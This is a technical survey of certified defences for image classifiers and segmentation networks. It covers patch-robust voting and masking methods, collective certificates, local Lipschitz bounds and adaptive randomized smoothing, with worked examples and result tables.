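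BagCert, Metzen and Yatsura's method, collects its votes in a single run of a convolutional network with small receptive fields. It also uses a better test. Suppose the predicted class leads by 5 votes, and the patch can touch three features that together contribute 1 to that lead. The simple rule requires a lead above 6, so it cannot certify the prediction. But the untouched features give a lead of 4, and three votes controlled by the attacker can reduce this only to 1. BagCert makes this calculation for every patch position. With the same network, the better test raised certified accuracy by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 18.9% to 22.9% on ImageNet, against patches covering 2% of the image.

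PatchGuard deletes suspicious features instead of clipping large scores. For each class, it sets negative scores to zero, finds the 6-by-6 window with the most evidence for that class, and removes it. Let t be the evidence for a rival class outside the patch and e the evidence that the attacker creates inside it. The deleted window has the most evidence of any window, so it holds at least e. Removing it from the total of t + e leaves the rival a final score of at most t, however large the attacker makes e.

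The true class can lose two windows, because the patch may erase one and the defence may then delete another. PatchGuard certifies the image if, for every patch position, the true class's remaining evidence exceeds the most any other class could have. On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, it certified 26.0% of images, compared with 7.1% for Clipped BagNet. Xiang and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the deletion step and partly to training the network for certification.

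### Masking the image instead

PatchCleanser, from Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, needs no small receptive fields and works with any classifier. It covers parts of the image with masks, placed so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever the patch is. The difficulty is to tell which masked prediction to trust, because the attacker may control all the predictions where the patch is still visible. PatchCleanser settles this with two rounds:

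1. It classifies the image under each mask separately. If all the predictions agree, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every possible second mask. If all these two-mask predictions repeat the minority label, it returns that label. If no minority label passes, it returns the majority label.

An image can be certified if the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks, including the same mask twice. Let m be a mask that hides the patch. The attacked and clean images are identical under m, so the network labels the attacked image correctly whether m is used alone or with any other mask. A unanimous first round must therefore be correct.

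If another mask leads to a wrong minority label, adding m as the second mask again leaves only clean pixels, so the network predicts the correct label. The two-mask predictions then disagree, and PatchCleanser rejects the wrong label. PatchCleanser can't return a wrong majority label either, because the correct label is then in the minority and passes the test.

Masking keeps the network's receptive field over the whole image, but it takes many runs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports 666 runs per image, which matches 36 single masks plus their 630 pairs. If the predictions for a clean image agree across the 36 single masks, those runs are enough to label it.

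The classifier must also recognise masked images, and ordinary training may not teach it to. In the traffic-sign tests, with patches covering 2.4% of the image, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of images with a wide convolutional network and 4.8% with ResNet-50. Training the same networks on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. Without this training, PatchCleanser reduced one network's accuracy under real attacks from 76.1% to 72.8%.

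### Accuracy and speed on ImageNet

Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small squares, have improved both voting and masking. According to *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021), they handle mostly blank images well, as de-randomized smoothing requires. The later voting methods ViP and VOT-CrossCert also use transformers. *PatchCURE* (2023) combines masking with transformers with limited receptive fields, which lets a user trade accuracy for speed.

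The table gives accuracies on ImageNet for square patches that cover about 2% of the image. The figures come from several papers, with somewhat different networks and image sizes.

| Method | How it limits the patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | Clipped local scores | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| De-randomized smoothing | Votes from columns | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | Deletion of suspicious features | 54.6% | 26.0% |
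| Smoothed vision transformer | Votes from image pieces | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| ViP | Votes from image pieces | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| VOT-CrossCert | Votes from image pieces | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| PatchCURE with a transformer | Masks and limited receptive fields | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| PatchCleanser with a transformer | Pairs of masks | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| MRCert | Up to four masks at once | 81.3% | 39.5% |

The methods with small convolutional networks are much faster. On one graphics card, PatchGuard with BagNet took 16.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 11.8 for an undefended ResNet-50 and 388 for voting over columns. BagCert certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in about 7 minutes, or 8 milliseconds each. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) report 34 hours for *MRCert* on the same number of images, about 2.4 seconds each, and cite 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser. These runs used different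 hardware, but hardware alone can't explain a gap of more than two orders of magnitude.

MRCert has a lower certified accuracy than PatchCleanser because it offers a stronger guarantee. PatchCleanser certifies clean, labelled test images, whereas a deployed system receives unlabelled images that may already carry a patch. A certifier must then compare the masked predictions with the network's prediction on the unmasked image. If a patch has caused a misclassification, the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label, so the predictions differ and certification fails. Double masking therefore can't certify any attacked image that the undefended network misclassifies.

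MRCert avoids this problem by applying three or four masks at once, so it can account for both a patch already present and a second one that an attacker might add. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches. Among the attacked images that fooled the undefended network, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1%, while PatchCURE did so for none. With 32-pixel patches, MRCert did so for 24.8%. At this patch size, MRCert can also guarantee in advance, for 15.6% of clean images, that it will certify every patched version.

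*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher certified accuracy, but its proof is incomplete. Using a single round of masking, it reports 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy at the same patch size, compared with 82.4% and 64.9% for MSGreedyCutout, the strongest earlier transformer-based defence in its comparison. Its theorems prove that k masks, six in the main tests, hide the patch wherever it is, but not that the vote then returns the right label. When predictions disagree, CertMask returns a label that appears exactly k times. A patch could meet this condition by changing exactly k of the predictions from masks that don't hide it to the same wrong label, so 75.5% is not an established certified accuracy.

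### What a small receptive field costs

On ImageNet, an undefended BagNet with 17-pixel receptive fields has a clean accuracy of 56.5%, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50. The network can recognise a texture or an ear, but not how the parts of an object fit together. This loss also limits certified accuracy, which can't exceed clean accuracy.

The smallest receptive field is therefore not the best. The next table shows PatchGuard's results on ImageNette, an easier set of ten ImageNet classes, for patches covering 2% of the image. The count of touched features uses the formula above with a 32-pixel patch.

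| Receptive field | Features a patch can touch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 pixels | 64 | 96.3% | 86.0% |
| 17 pixels | 36 | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| 9 pixels | 25 | 91.8% | 82.8% |

Shrinking the receptive field from 33 to 17 pixels nearly halves the number of features at risk and reduces accuracy only slightly. Shrinking it further to 9 pixels protects a few more features, but the network makes so many more mistakes that certified accuracy falls.

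The same choice applies to transformers. In *PatchCURE*'s tests, clean accuracy fell as the receptive field shrank from 224 by 32 pixels to 32 by 32. But the network with the smaller field lost less certified accuracy as the patches grew, so expecting larger patches is a reason to choose a smaller field.

### Many outputs and one perturbation

Some networks produce many outputs for one image. A multi-label classifier predicts separately whether the image contains a dog, a car or a person, and a segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. The simplest approach is to certify each output independently. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each label as a separate yes-or-no problem, so it can apply PatchCleanser to multi-label classifiers.

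Separate certificates are sound, but they can greatly overstate the total damage. An attacker may be able to change any one of 100 answers, but not all of them with the same perturbation. A collective certificate bounds how many answers a single perturbation can change.

The earlier count gives such a bound for patches. If a segmentation network has one output per pixel and receptive fields 101 pixels wide, a 32-by-32-pixel patch can affect at most 32 + 101 − 1 = 132 outputs per axis, or 17,424 in total. That is 1.7% of the pixels in a 1,024-by-1,024 image, so at least 98.3% of the predicted labels stay the same wherever the patch is placed.

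When the attacker may change the whole image by a Euclidean length of at most r, the bound comes from an optimization problem. Suppose output n depends only on the inputs in its receptive field Fₙ, and has a certified radius rₙ. The attacker can change this output only if the part of the perturbation inside Fₙ has a length of at least rₙ. Let bᵢ be the squared change to input i, and let tₙ be 1 if the attacker changes output n and 0 if not. The largest possible number of changed outputs is at most the solution of

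maximise Σ tₙ

subject to Σ bᵢ ≤ r², where the sum runs over all inputs,

and Σ bᵢ ≥ rₙ² tₙ for every output n, where the sum runs over the inputs in Fₙ.

This is a mixed-integer program. Letting each tₙ take any value between 0 and 1 relaxes it to a linear program, which is much quicker to solve and still gives a safe upper bound.

For example, suppose 100 outputs have receptive fields that don't overlap, each with a certified radius of 0.1, and the attacker has r = 0.5. Separate certificates can't rule out a change in all 100 outputs, because 0.5 exceeds every radius. But changing each output requires a squared norm of at least 0.1² = 0.01 in its receptive field, and the total is at most 0.5² = 0.25, so the attacker can change at most 25 outputs and at least 75 stay unchanged. If every receptive field covered the whole image, the same perturbation would count in full towards every output,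 and the bound on changed outputs would be 100 again.

### More noise far from the output

Modern segmentation networks usually have receptive fields that cover most of the image, because context improves their predictions, but a pixel's label still depends mostly on what is nearby. Schuchardt and colleagues designed localized smoothing to use this weaker kind of locality. Unlike ordinary randomized smoothing, it adds little noise near each output's position and more noise further away. The distant noise does little harm because the prediction barely depends on those pixels.

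The certificate follows from the ordinary smoothing formula after a change of scale. Let σₙᵢ be the noise level at input i when the network computes output n. Dividing each input by its own noise level gives noise with a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. If the top class wins with probability pₙ, the prediction therefore stays the same as long as

Σ bᵢ/σₙᵢ² < (Φ⁻¹(pₙ))².

A change in a noisy region counts for less. To obtain a collective certificate, one replaces the receptive-field constraint in the optimization problem with

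Σ bᵢ/σₙᵢ² ≥ (Φ⁻¹(pₙ))² tₙ.

For example, two outputs at opposite ends of an image might each have pₙ = 0.977, so that Φ⁻¹(pₙ) = 2. For each output, the noise level is 0.25 in the half of the image near it and 1 in the other half. Changing one output then takes a perturbation of length at least 0.5 in the near half, or at least 2 in the far half. Changing both takes a length of at least 0.69, a minimum reached when the squared length is split equally between the halves, so at least one output is safe if r = 0.6. If the noise level were 0.25 everywhere and the probabilities stayed the same, both outputs would have the same constraint, and the certificate could not rule out a single perturbation of length 0.5 that changes both.

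This takes a lot of computation because outputs in different parts of the image need different noise, so they also need separate noisy copies of it. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) cites a run that used 153,600 samples and took 1,204 seconds for one image from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. That is about 15 times as many samples as SegCertify used, an earlier smoothing method that adds the same noise for every output.

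A SegCertify certificate for a whole image must hold for all its pixels at once, so each pixel needs stronger evidence than a single prediction would. For one prediction with an allowed error of 0.001, ten unanimous samples are enough to show that a class has a majority. If that error is divided equally among 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a pixel needs 30 samples even when they are unanimous, and many more when they disagree. SegCertify uses a less conservative correction for multiple tests and abstains on pixels where the evidence is too weak.

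### Fast Lipschitz certificates for segmentation

Massena and colleagues avoid sampling by building a segmentation network with a known Lipschitz constant L. They start from DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network, and constrain its layers as in Lipschitz classifiers. A perturbation of length r can then move the vector of scores for all pixels and classes by a distance of at most L · r.

For one pixel, the usual formula gives a certified radius rₙ equal to its margin divided by √2 · L. Changing the pixel's label requires a change of at least L · rₙ in its scores. Different pixels have different scores, so the squares of these changes add up, and the pixels that an attacker changes must satisfy

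Σ rₙ² ≤ r².

The attacker does best by choosing the pixels with the smallest radii. The certifier therefore adds up the squared radii, from smallest to largest, until the sum would exceed r². Pixels that the network already gets wrong count as radius zero. This collective certificate works even if every pixel's receptive field covers the whole image.

The gain over separate certificates can be large. Suppose L = 1 and every pixel of a 1,024-by-1,024 image has a margin of 0.001. The separate radii are 0.0007, so no pixel has a certificate at r = 0.1. With the sum, however, an attacker can change the predictions for at most 20,000 pixels, or 1.9% of the image. Unlike SegCertify, this certificate doesn't identify which pixels are safe.

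The table compares the two methods on 1,024-by-1,024 Cityscapes images. Certified pixel accuracy is the share of pixels guaranteed to remain correct under any attack of the stated radius. Pixels on which SegCertify abstains count as wrong. SegCertify ran on 100 images with an unconstrained DeepLabV3 and an error probability of 0.001.

| Radius | Method | Runs per image | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
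|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 s |

The Lipschitz certificate is about 600 times faster, and it is the only one of the two fast enough for video. But SegCertify is more accurate once it has enough samples, and it leads by 7.5 percentage points at the larger radius. When both methods certified the same Lipschitz network on smaller pictures of pets, SegCertify needed more than 1,000 samples to do better than the Lipschitz bound. Its advantage on Cityscapes with only 80 to 120 samples therefore probably comes from the more accurate unconstrained network.

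Both radii are small for images of this size. A change of length 0.1, spread evenly over all the colour values, alters each by about 0.014 of a grey level.

A network can also have high pixel accuracy but weak protection for the objects that matter. Massena and colleagues applied the method to images of the bowel, where the network has to mark polyps. The certificate guarantees that an attack can make the network miss at most 61.2% of polyp pixels at a radius of 0.1, and at most 87.1% at 0.3. Real attacks may do much less damage. On the pet pictures, the gap between the certificate and the strongest attacks grew with the radius.

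Part of this gap exists because the proof allows any change of length L · r to the scores, including changes that no perturbation of the image can produce. Massena and colleagues suggest using receptive fields to rule some of these out. The collective bound would then use both the network's limited sensitivity and its locality, but nobody has yet shown that the combined calculation can run in real time.

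## Tighten the bound around the input at hand

A global Lipschitz constant must hold for every input, but a network may be far less sensitive near the image that needs a certificate. For AlexNet, Zou and colleagues found a global bound of about 2,510, while the largest local value among 500 photographs was 1.44.

To compute each local value, Zou and colleagues recorded which ReLUs were on at the photograph and which inputs the max-pooling layers selected. With these choices fixed, the convolutional layers reduce to a single matrix, whose spectral norm is the steepest slope at that photograph. They attribute the gap to ReLUs and max-pooling, which tend to shrink distances, as well as to the mismatch between layers that loosens any product of norms.

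Slopes at sampled photographs give only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the figure of 1.44 cannot certify robustness by itself. A slight change to a photograph can switch on units that were off and make the network steeper. The slopes also depend on the kind of image, and were much smaller on average for random noise than for photographs of tench, a fish.

Local slopes are more directly useful to an attacker. Zou and colleagues moved each of 50 images in its steepest direction, and changes of around 1% of the image's norm were enough to alter AlexNet's predictions.

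### Delete the units that cannot change

A sound local bound has to cover every point in a ball around the input. One way to obtain it takes four steps:

1. Choose a radius R and compute lower and upper limits for every unit over the ball, for example by interval propagation.
2. Find the units whose output cannot change. A ReLU is provably off if its upper limit is at most zero. A clipped ReLU, which never outputs more than a threshold θ, is provably saturated if its lower limit is at least θ.
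3. For each of these units, delete its row from the matrix that feeds it and its column from the matrix that it feeds.
4. Multiply the spectral norms of the remaining matrices.

The resulting bound is valid because a fixed unit gives the same output for any two inputs in the ball, so it adds nothing to the difference between the network's outputs. Deleting rows and columns never increases a spectral norm, so the local bound is never looser than the global product.

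A small three-layer network shows how much this can help. Its first two matrices are both diagonal, with entries 3, 2 and 1. Each is followed by ReLUs clipped at θ = 1, and the last matrix adds up the three results to give the output y. The spectral norms are 3, 3 and √3, so the global bound is 9√3, or about 15.6. For the input x = (1, −1, 0) and a Euclidean radius of R = 0.1, the limits are:

| Unit | Input to first layer's ReLU | Output | Input to second layer's ReLU | Output |
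|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | −2.2 to −1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

Only the third unit in each layer can vary. After the deletions, each matrix has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1, so the local bound is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. This is also the exact local constant, because y equals 1 + max(x₃, 0) throughout the ball.

Suppose y is the predicted class's lead over its only rival. At x the lead is 1, and the bound applies to the lead itself, so the certified radius is 1/L without the usual √2. The global bound certifies 1/15.6 = 0.064. The local bound would allow a radius of 1, but it has been proved only for R = 0.1, so the certificate stops there. A larger ball can therefore help, until too many units start to vary:

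| Radius R of the ball | Units that can vary | Local bound L | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.67 | Unit 3 in both layers | 1 | R, so at most 0.67 |
| 0.67 to 0.89 | Also unit 1 in the first layer | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.89 to 1 | Also unit 1 in the second layer | 12.7 | 0.079 |
| Above 1 | All | 15.6 | 0.064 |

The best choice is R = 0.67, which certifies a radius about ten times the global one. The true distance to the nearest point with no lead, (0, −1, 0), is 1. Once R exceeds 1, no unit is fixed and the local bound equals the global bound.

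The same network shows why using the slope at a single point is unsafe. At (1, −1, −0.01) the slope is exactly zero, yet lowering x₁ from 1 to 0 removes the whole lead. A bound based on that slope alone would wrongly imply that no change can affect the prediction.

A unit that is provably on can't be deleted, because it passes changes to the next layer. Merging the matrices on either side of such units is an alternative, but it can give a larger bound than the global one, because separating these units from the undecided ones turns the product into a sum, which has four terms in a network with two hidden layers.

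In a convolutional layer, the fixed units usually differ from one position to another, so deleting them leaves a layer that is no longer a true convolution. The Fourier transform therefore doesn't give its norm. Power iteration still works, with its usual error term, if each step applies the ordinary convolution and sets the fixed units to zero. The certifier must repeat this calculation for every image, whereas it computes global norms only once.

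### Sparse local Lipschitz predictors

In *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022), the certifier can choose how many of the units that are off at the input to delete. Deleting more units lowers the Lipschitz constant, but the bound then holds in a smaller ball.

Suppose a ReLU has weights w and bias b, and its layer receives the input t. If w·t + b is negative, the unit is off, and it stays off until t has moved by at least

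d = |w·t + b| / ‖w‖.

The method deletes the s inactive units with the largest values of d. The bound holds as long as the layer's input moves by no more than the smallest d among the deleted units.

For example, suppose a layer has a diagonal matrix with entries 4, 2 and 1, and the prediction cannot change until the layer's output has moved by 0.5. Unit 1 is off with d = 0.3, unit 2 is off with d = 0.1, and unit 3 is on.

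| Deleted units | Bound holds within | Lipschitz constant | Radius the margin allows | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any distance | 4 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Unit 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Units 1 and 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Deleting one unit doubles the certified radius, but deleting both makes it smaller than it was originally. A method that required every unit to keep its state would do badly here, because a single unit close to switching would limit the certificate.

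In a deeper network, earlier layers can amplify a change before it reaches a given unit. Let dₖ be the smallest switching distance among the deleted units in layer k, and let ℓₖ be the spectral norm of that layer's matrix after the deletions. The bound holds for input changes no longer than

R = the smallest value of dₖ / (ℓ₁ℓ₂ … ℓₖ₋₁) over all layers k.

The certified radius is the smaller of R and M/(2‖A‖ℓ₁ℓ₂ … ℓ_K), where M is the margin, A is the final layer's matrix and K is the number of hidden layers. The argument behind the ordinary margin formula shows that the 2 could be √2. An implementation should use the expression for R above, which follows the paper's general lemma. The paper's corollary for ReLU networks also divides by ℓₖ, which would make R too large if ℓₖ were less than 1.

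Muthukumar and Sulam use a binary search over the certified radius to avoid trying every combination of deletions, since the number of combinations grows exponentially with depth. For each trial radius, the algorithm goes through the layers in order, deletes every unit that a change of that size cannot switch on, and checks whether the margin is large enough. They proved that if this check fails, no other choice of deletions can certify that radius with the same formula.

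Many units can often be deleted. In a digit classifier with two hidden layers, at most half the units in each layer were active on any validation image. Muthukumar and Sulam say the Lipschitz constant typically falls by a factor of two to three.

Muthukumar and Sulam also compared certified accuracy on handwritten digits and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, using networks with two hidden layers of 500 units. RecurJac, which bounds the network's derivatives entry by entry, did best on networks with ordinary training. When training included a penalty that pushed the weights towards orthogonality, the sparse method did best on digits and was among the best on SVHN. It was also considerably faster than RecurJac. They used only fully connected networks here and left convolutional networks to future work.

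### ECLipsE-Gen-Local

Deletion only applies to units with a slope of exactly zero. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) gives every unit its own range of possible slopes. LipSDP, the semidefinite program that bounds all layers jointly, normally lets each slope lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but the range can be much narrower over a small ball. For example, a ReLU that is provably on has a slope of exactly 1, and a tanh unit with an input between 1 and 2 has a slope between 0.07 and 0.42.

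The method works through the network one layer at a time:

1. It bounds how far each unit's input can move from its value at the clean image, using a Lipschitz bound for that unit and the radius of the ball.
2. It finds the smallest and largest slopes the unit can have over that range.
3. It uses these slopes in a small semidefinite program for the layer, then passes a matrix that summarises the result to the next layer.

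If every unit in a layer has a known slope, the method merges the layer with the next one, so it can use units that are always on as well as units that are always off. Its running time grows only linearly with depth. Of its three versions, Acc is the most accurate and chooses a separate multiplier for each unit, Fast uses one multiplier per layer, and CF replaces the semidefinite program with a closed formula.

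The slope rule is sound, but the paper's printed formula for ELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, is wrong. For negative inputs v, ELU has a slope of γeᵛ, where γ is a constant. This is less than γ, which the formula gives as the smallest slope. An implementation should calculate the range of slopes from the general rule, and the paper's ELU results are valid only if its code does so.

Xu and Sivaranjani first tested random ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 units, over a ball of radius 1. Acc gave bounds about as tight as LipSDP's, and sometimes much tighter. Its running time grew linearly with depth, while LipSDP's grew rapidly.

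On ELU networks with 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 units, LipSDP finished within the one-hour limit only when the network was split into ten-layer blocks. The split version took roughly as long as Acc but used three processor cores instead of one. Acc's bound was more than 10⁷ times smaller than the split version's on one network with 40 layers, and more than 10⁹ times smaller on one with 60. In these extreme cases, the random network is almost flat around the input. Part of the gain also comes from Acc treating the network as a whole, since the split version multiplies separate bounds for the blocks.

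The gain from a local bound depends strongly on the radius of the ball. For a random network with 30 layers of 128 leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope for negative inputs, the product of the layer norms was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, but the slope at the centre of the ball was only 0.0015. As the radius shrank from 5 to 1/3,125, Acc's bound fell sharply at 1/25 and Fast's at 1/125, and both then approached the slope at the centre. No valid bound can be below that slope, so both were nearly tight in the smallest balls. Over large regions, local bounds are close to global ones, and Xu and Sivaranjani recommend a global method because it takes less computation.

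The improvement on a trained network was far smaller. The experiment used Fast to certify 20 images on a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 ELUs, trying balls with radii from 1/256 to 1/2. The mean certified radius was 6.14 times the radius certified with the product of the layer norms. That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of local information, because a global bound that treats the layers jointly would also improve on the product. These networks were also all fully connected, and extending the method to convolutional networks is future work.

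### Linearity grafting

If we can change the network, we can also replace undecided ReLUs with straight lines. Chen and colleagues introduced this technique, called linearity grafting, in 2022 to reduce the number of cases an exact verifier must examine. *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) instead uses it to tighten local Lipschitz bounds. A line γy + ω has slope γ everywhere, so it needs no relaxation.

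Chen and colleagues replaced ReLUs that were often undecided but had little effect on the network, whereas Han and Kim look for undecided ReLUs with a large effect on the bound. They score each unit by the width of its input range multiplied by the size of its connection to a selected unit in the next layer, taking the largest value over a set of images. Working backwards from the last hidden layer, they generally choose the 15% of units with the highest scores from the 80% most often undecided. They then fine-tune the new network on attacked images, with an extra loss meant to push the remaining ReLUs towards being always on or always off.

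Their theory claims that grafting lines with a slope of at most 1 never increases the exact local Lipschitz constant. A network with one input and two ReLUs is a counterexample:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Both ReLUs are undecided near zero, and replacing each with a line of slope 1 gives x − (−x) = 2x, which has a constant of 2. A bound that lets each ReLU's slope vary independently between 0 and 1 would also have been 2 before the change. Grafting lines with slopes in that range can therefore tighten the computed bound while making the network more sensitive. The certifier must calculate both the margin and the bound on the new network, and any certificate applies only to that network.

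Han and Kim measure changes in both inputs and scores by the largest change in any single value. If L is the Lipschitz constant under this measure, changing each input value by at most ε changes each score by at most Lε. The gap M between the top two scores can then shrink by at most 2Lε, so the certified radius is M/(2L).

Han and Kim's tests, unlike those of the other two methods, include convolutional networks, the largest with 17 million parameters. They allowed changes of up to 0.1 on handwritten digits and 2/255 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. They report that grafting improved certified robustness and reduced the local constant to about the level of networks trained specifically for certification, although their own networks had no such training.

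## Fit the smoothing noise and the denoiser to the data

Randomized smoothing can also adapt to the image at hand. Its radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(p), depends on both the noise level σ and the probability p that a noisy copy gets the top class. The best compromise between them differs from image to image, as three made-up examples show:

| Image | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | p = 0.99, radius 0.58 | p = 0.90, radius 0.64 | p = 0.70, radius 0.52 |
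| Easy | p = 0.999, radius 0.77 | p = 0.99, radius 1.16 | p = 0.95, radius 1.64 |
| Difficult | p = 0.85, radius 0.26 | p = 0.60, radius 0.13 | p = 0.45, no certificate |

With σ = 0.5 throughout, the easy image loses almost a third of its best radius and the difficult one loses half.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026) report that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 was 57.0% at a radius of 0.5 but zero at a radius of 1. Using 10,000 samples caps the certified radius at about 3.2σ, which is 0.8 in this case. With σ = 1.0, some images could still be certified at a radius of 2.5, but certified accuracy at radius zero was only 48.0%.

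### Why choosing σ for each image breaks the proof

Trying several noise levels σ on each image and keeping the one with the largest radius may not give a valid certificate. The system has to select σ again for an attacked image, and it may select a different value.

Suppose the system picks σ = 0.5 for the typical image above, with p = 0.90 and a radius of 0.64. An attacker then changes the image by a length of 0.3. The usual proof guarantees that the top class still gets at least 75% of the votes if the system keeps σ = 0.5. But if the system picks σ = 0.25 for the attacked image, it takes a vote over different noisy copies, which the proof does not cover. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a typical length of 28 when σ = 0.5 and 14 when σ = 0.25. The two sets of noisy copies barely overlap, so the network could give them different labels.

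The system can't reuse the clean image's σ, because it receives only the attacked image. Letting σ change slowly from one input to the next does not help much either. According to Sun and colleagues, Súkeník and co-authors showed in 2022 that the standard style of proof allows σ to vary very little.

### Storing the certified regions

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, repair the proof by giving the system a memory. They first search for the best σ by gradient ascent on the certified radius. For one image the search moved σ from 0.5 to 0.368, and for another from 0.25 to 0.423. The system then certifies the image with 100,000 noisy copies and stores the certified region with its label. When a new image conflicts with a stored region, one of two rules applies:

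- If the new image lies inside a stored region with a different label, it takes the stored label, and its own region shrinks to fit inside the stored one.
- If the new image lies outside but its region overlaps one with a different label, the system trims the new region until they no longer overlap.

With the same noise-trained networks, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 40.1% to 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0% to 53.6% on ImageNet. Using a separate σ for each image during training as well raised it to 50.4% and 58.4%. These figures use the best training noise for each radius, so a single system would not necessarily match them at every radius.

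The memory keeps the answers consistent, but the guarantee is weaker than an ordinary certificate because it depends on the order in which images arrive. Suppose an attacker submits an altered version of an image the system has never seen. No stored region covers it, so the system chooses a new σ and may return the wrong label. It then stores that label for the surrounding region. If the clean image arrives later and falls inside this region, it gets the wrong label too. Certified accuracy on clean test images therefore measures protection against attacks only if each clean image arrives before its altered versions.

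Alfarra and colleagues never found two overlapping regions with different labels in their experiments. But they used ordinary test images, which rarely lie so close together, so an attacker might still be able to create such a conflict. The memory also grows with every image and, as Sun and colleagues point out, prevents the system from processing images in parallel.

### Ellipsoidal regions with ANCER

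*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) also fits the shape of the noise. Each input value i gets its own noise level σᵢ, as in localized smoothing, so the certified region is an ellipsoid that extends rσᵢ along value i, where r = Φ⁻¹(p). *ANCER* searches for the σᵢ that maximise the volume of this region and reports the volume as a "proxy radius", which is r times the geometric mean of the σᵢ and equals the ordinary radius when all the σᵢ are the same.

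A certified region can have a large proxy radius and still be narrow in one direction. With two input values, noise levels of 0.5 and 2, and r = 1, the proxy radius is 1, but an attacker can leave the region by changing the first value by just over 0.5. The guarantee against Euclidean attacks depends only on the largest ball inside the ellipsoid, whose radius is r times the smallest σᵢ. ANCER's search is therefore also designed to keep this ball at least as large as the best one found with a single σ.

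The ball was often larger. Eiras and colleagues compared the methods on networks trained with noise, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 500 from ImageNet. The accuracies below are for Euclidean balls.

| Choice of noise | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | Time per image | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same σ for all images | 51% | 1.6 s | 56% | 41% | 109.5 s |
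| One σ per image | 62% | 1.8 s | 59% | 46% | 136.0 s |
| ANCER | 77% | 2.7 s | 70% | 62% | 147.0 s |

The extra computation is modest for such a large gain, but both adaptive methods rely on stored regions, so they share the same weakness to attacked images that arrive first. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that results can depend on input order and that running time grows with the memory. They consider ANCER best suited to offline use. For example, it could analyse a fixed set of images when no attacker can submit inputs.

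### Certifying the choice of σ

Dual Randomized Smoothing needs no memory. It relies on every image within a distance R_σ of x getting the same σ, which makes the usual proof work inside that ball. The certified radius of the whole system is then the smaller of R_σ and R_c, where R_c is the ordinary certified radius with that σ.

Choosing σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, is itself a classification problem, so Sun and colleagues certify it with randomized smoothing too:

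1. A first network, the estimator, votes on the best σ over noisy copies of the image. These copies always have the same noise level, σₑ, which is at least as large as every σ on the list. The vote gives R_σ.
2. A second network classifies new copies with the chosen σ, and its vote gives R_c.

For example, if σₑ = 1.0 and 95% of the estimator's votes go to σ = 0.5, then R_σ is 1.64. With p = 0.90 in the second vote, R_c is 0.64, which is also the final radius. If only 60% of the estimator's votes went to σ = 0.5, R_σ and the final radius would both drop to 0.25, however high p was.

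Either vote can give a false certificate because of sampling error, so the two votes share the total allowed error of 0.001. Halving the allowed error for each vote reduces the radius very little. In an example from a longer preprint of *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), with σ = 1.0 and 99% of 100,000 samples voting for the top class, the radius falls from 2.290 to 2.288. The proof checker Lean has also verified the proofs. The guarantee is pointwise and does not depend on earlier inputs.

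To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues first measure each training image's radius at every σ on the list. An image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 needs the middle level, whereas one with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 does almost as well with any of them. The training labels therefore give the middle level a weight of 0.71 for the first image and 0.36 for the second. Another loss term makes the estimator's output more consistent across noisy copies of an image, so that R_σ limits the final radius less often.

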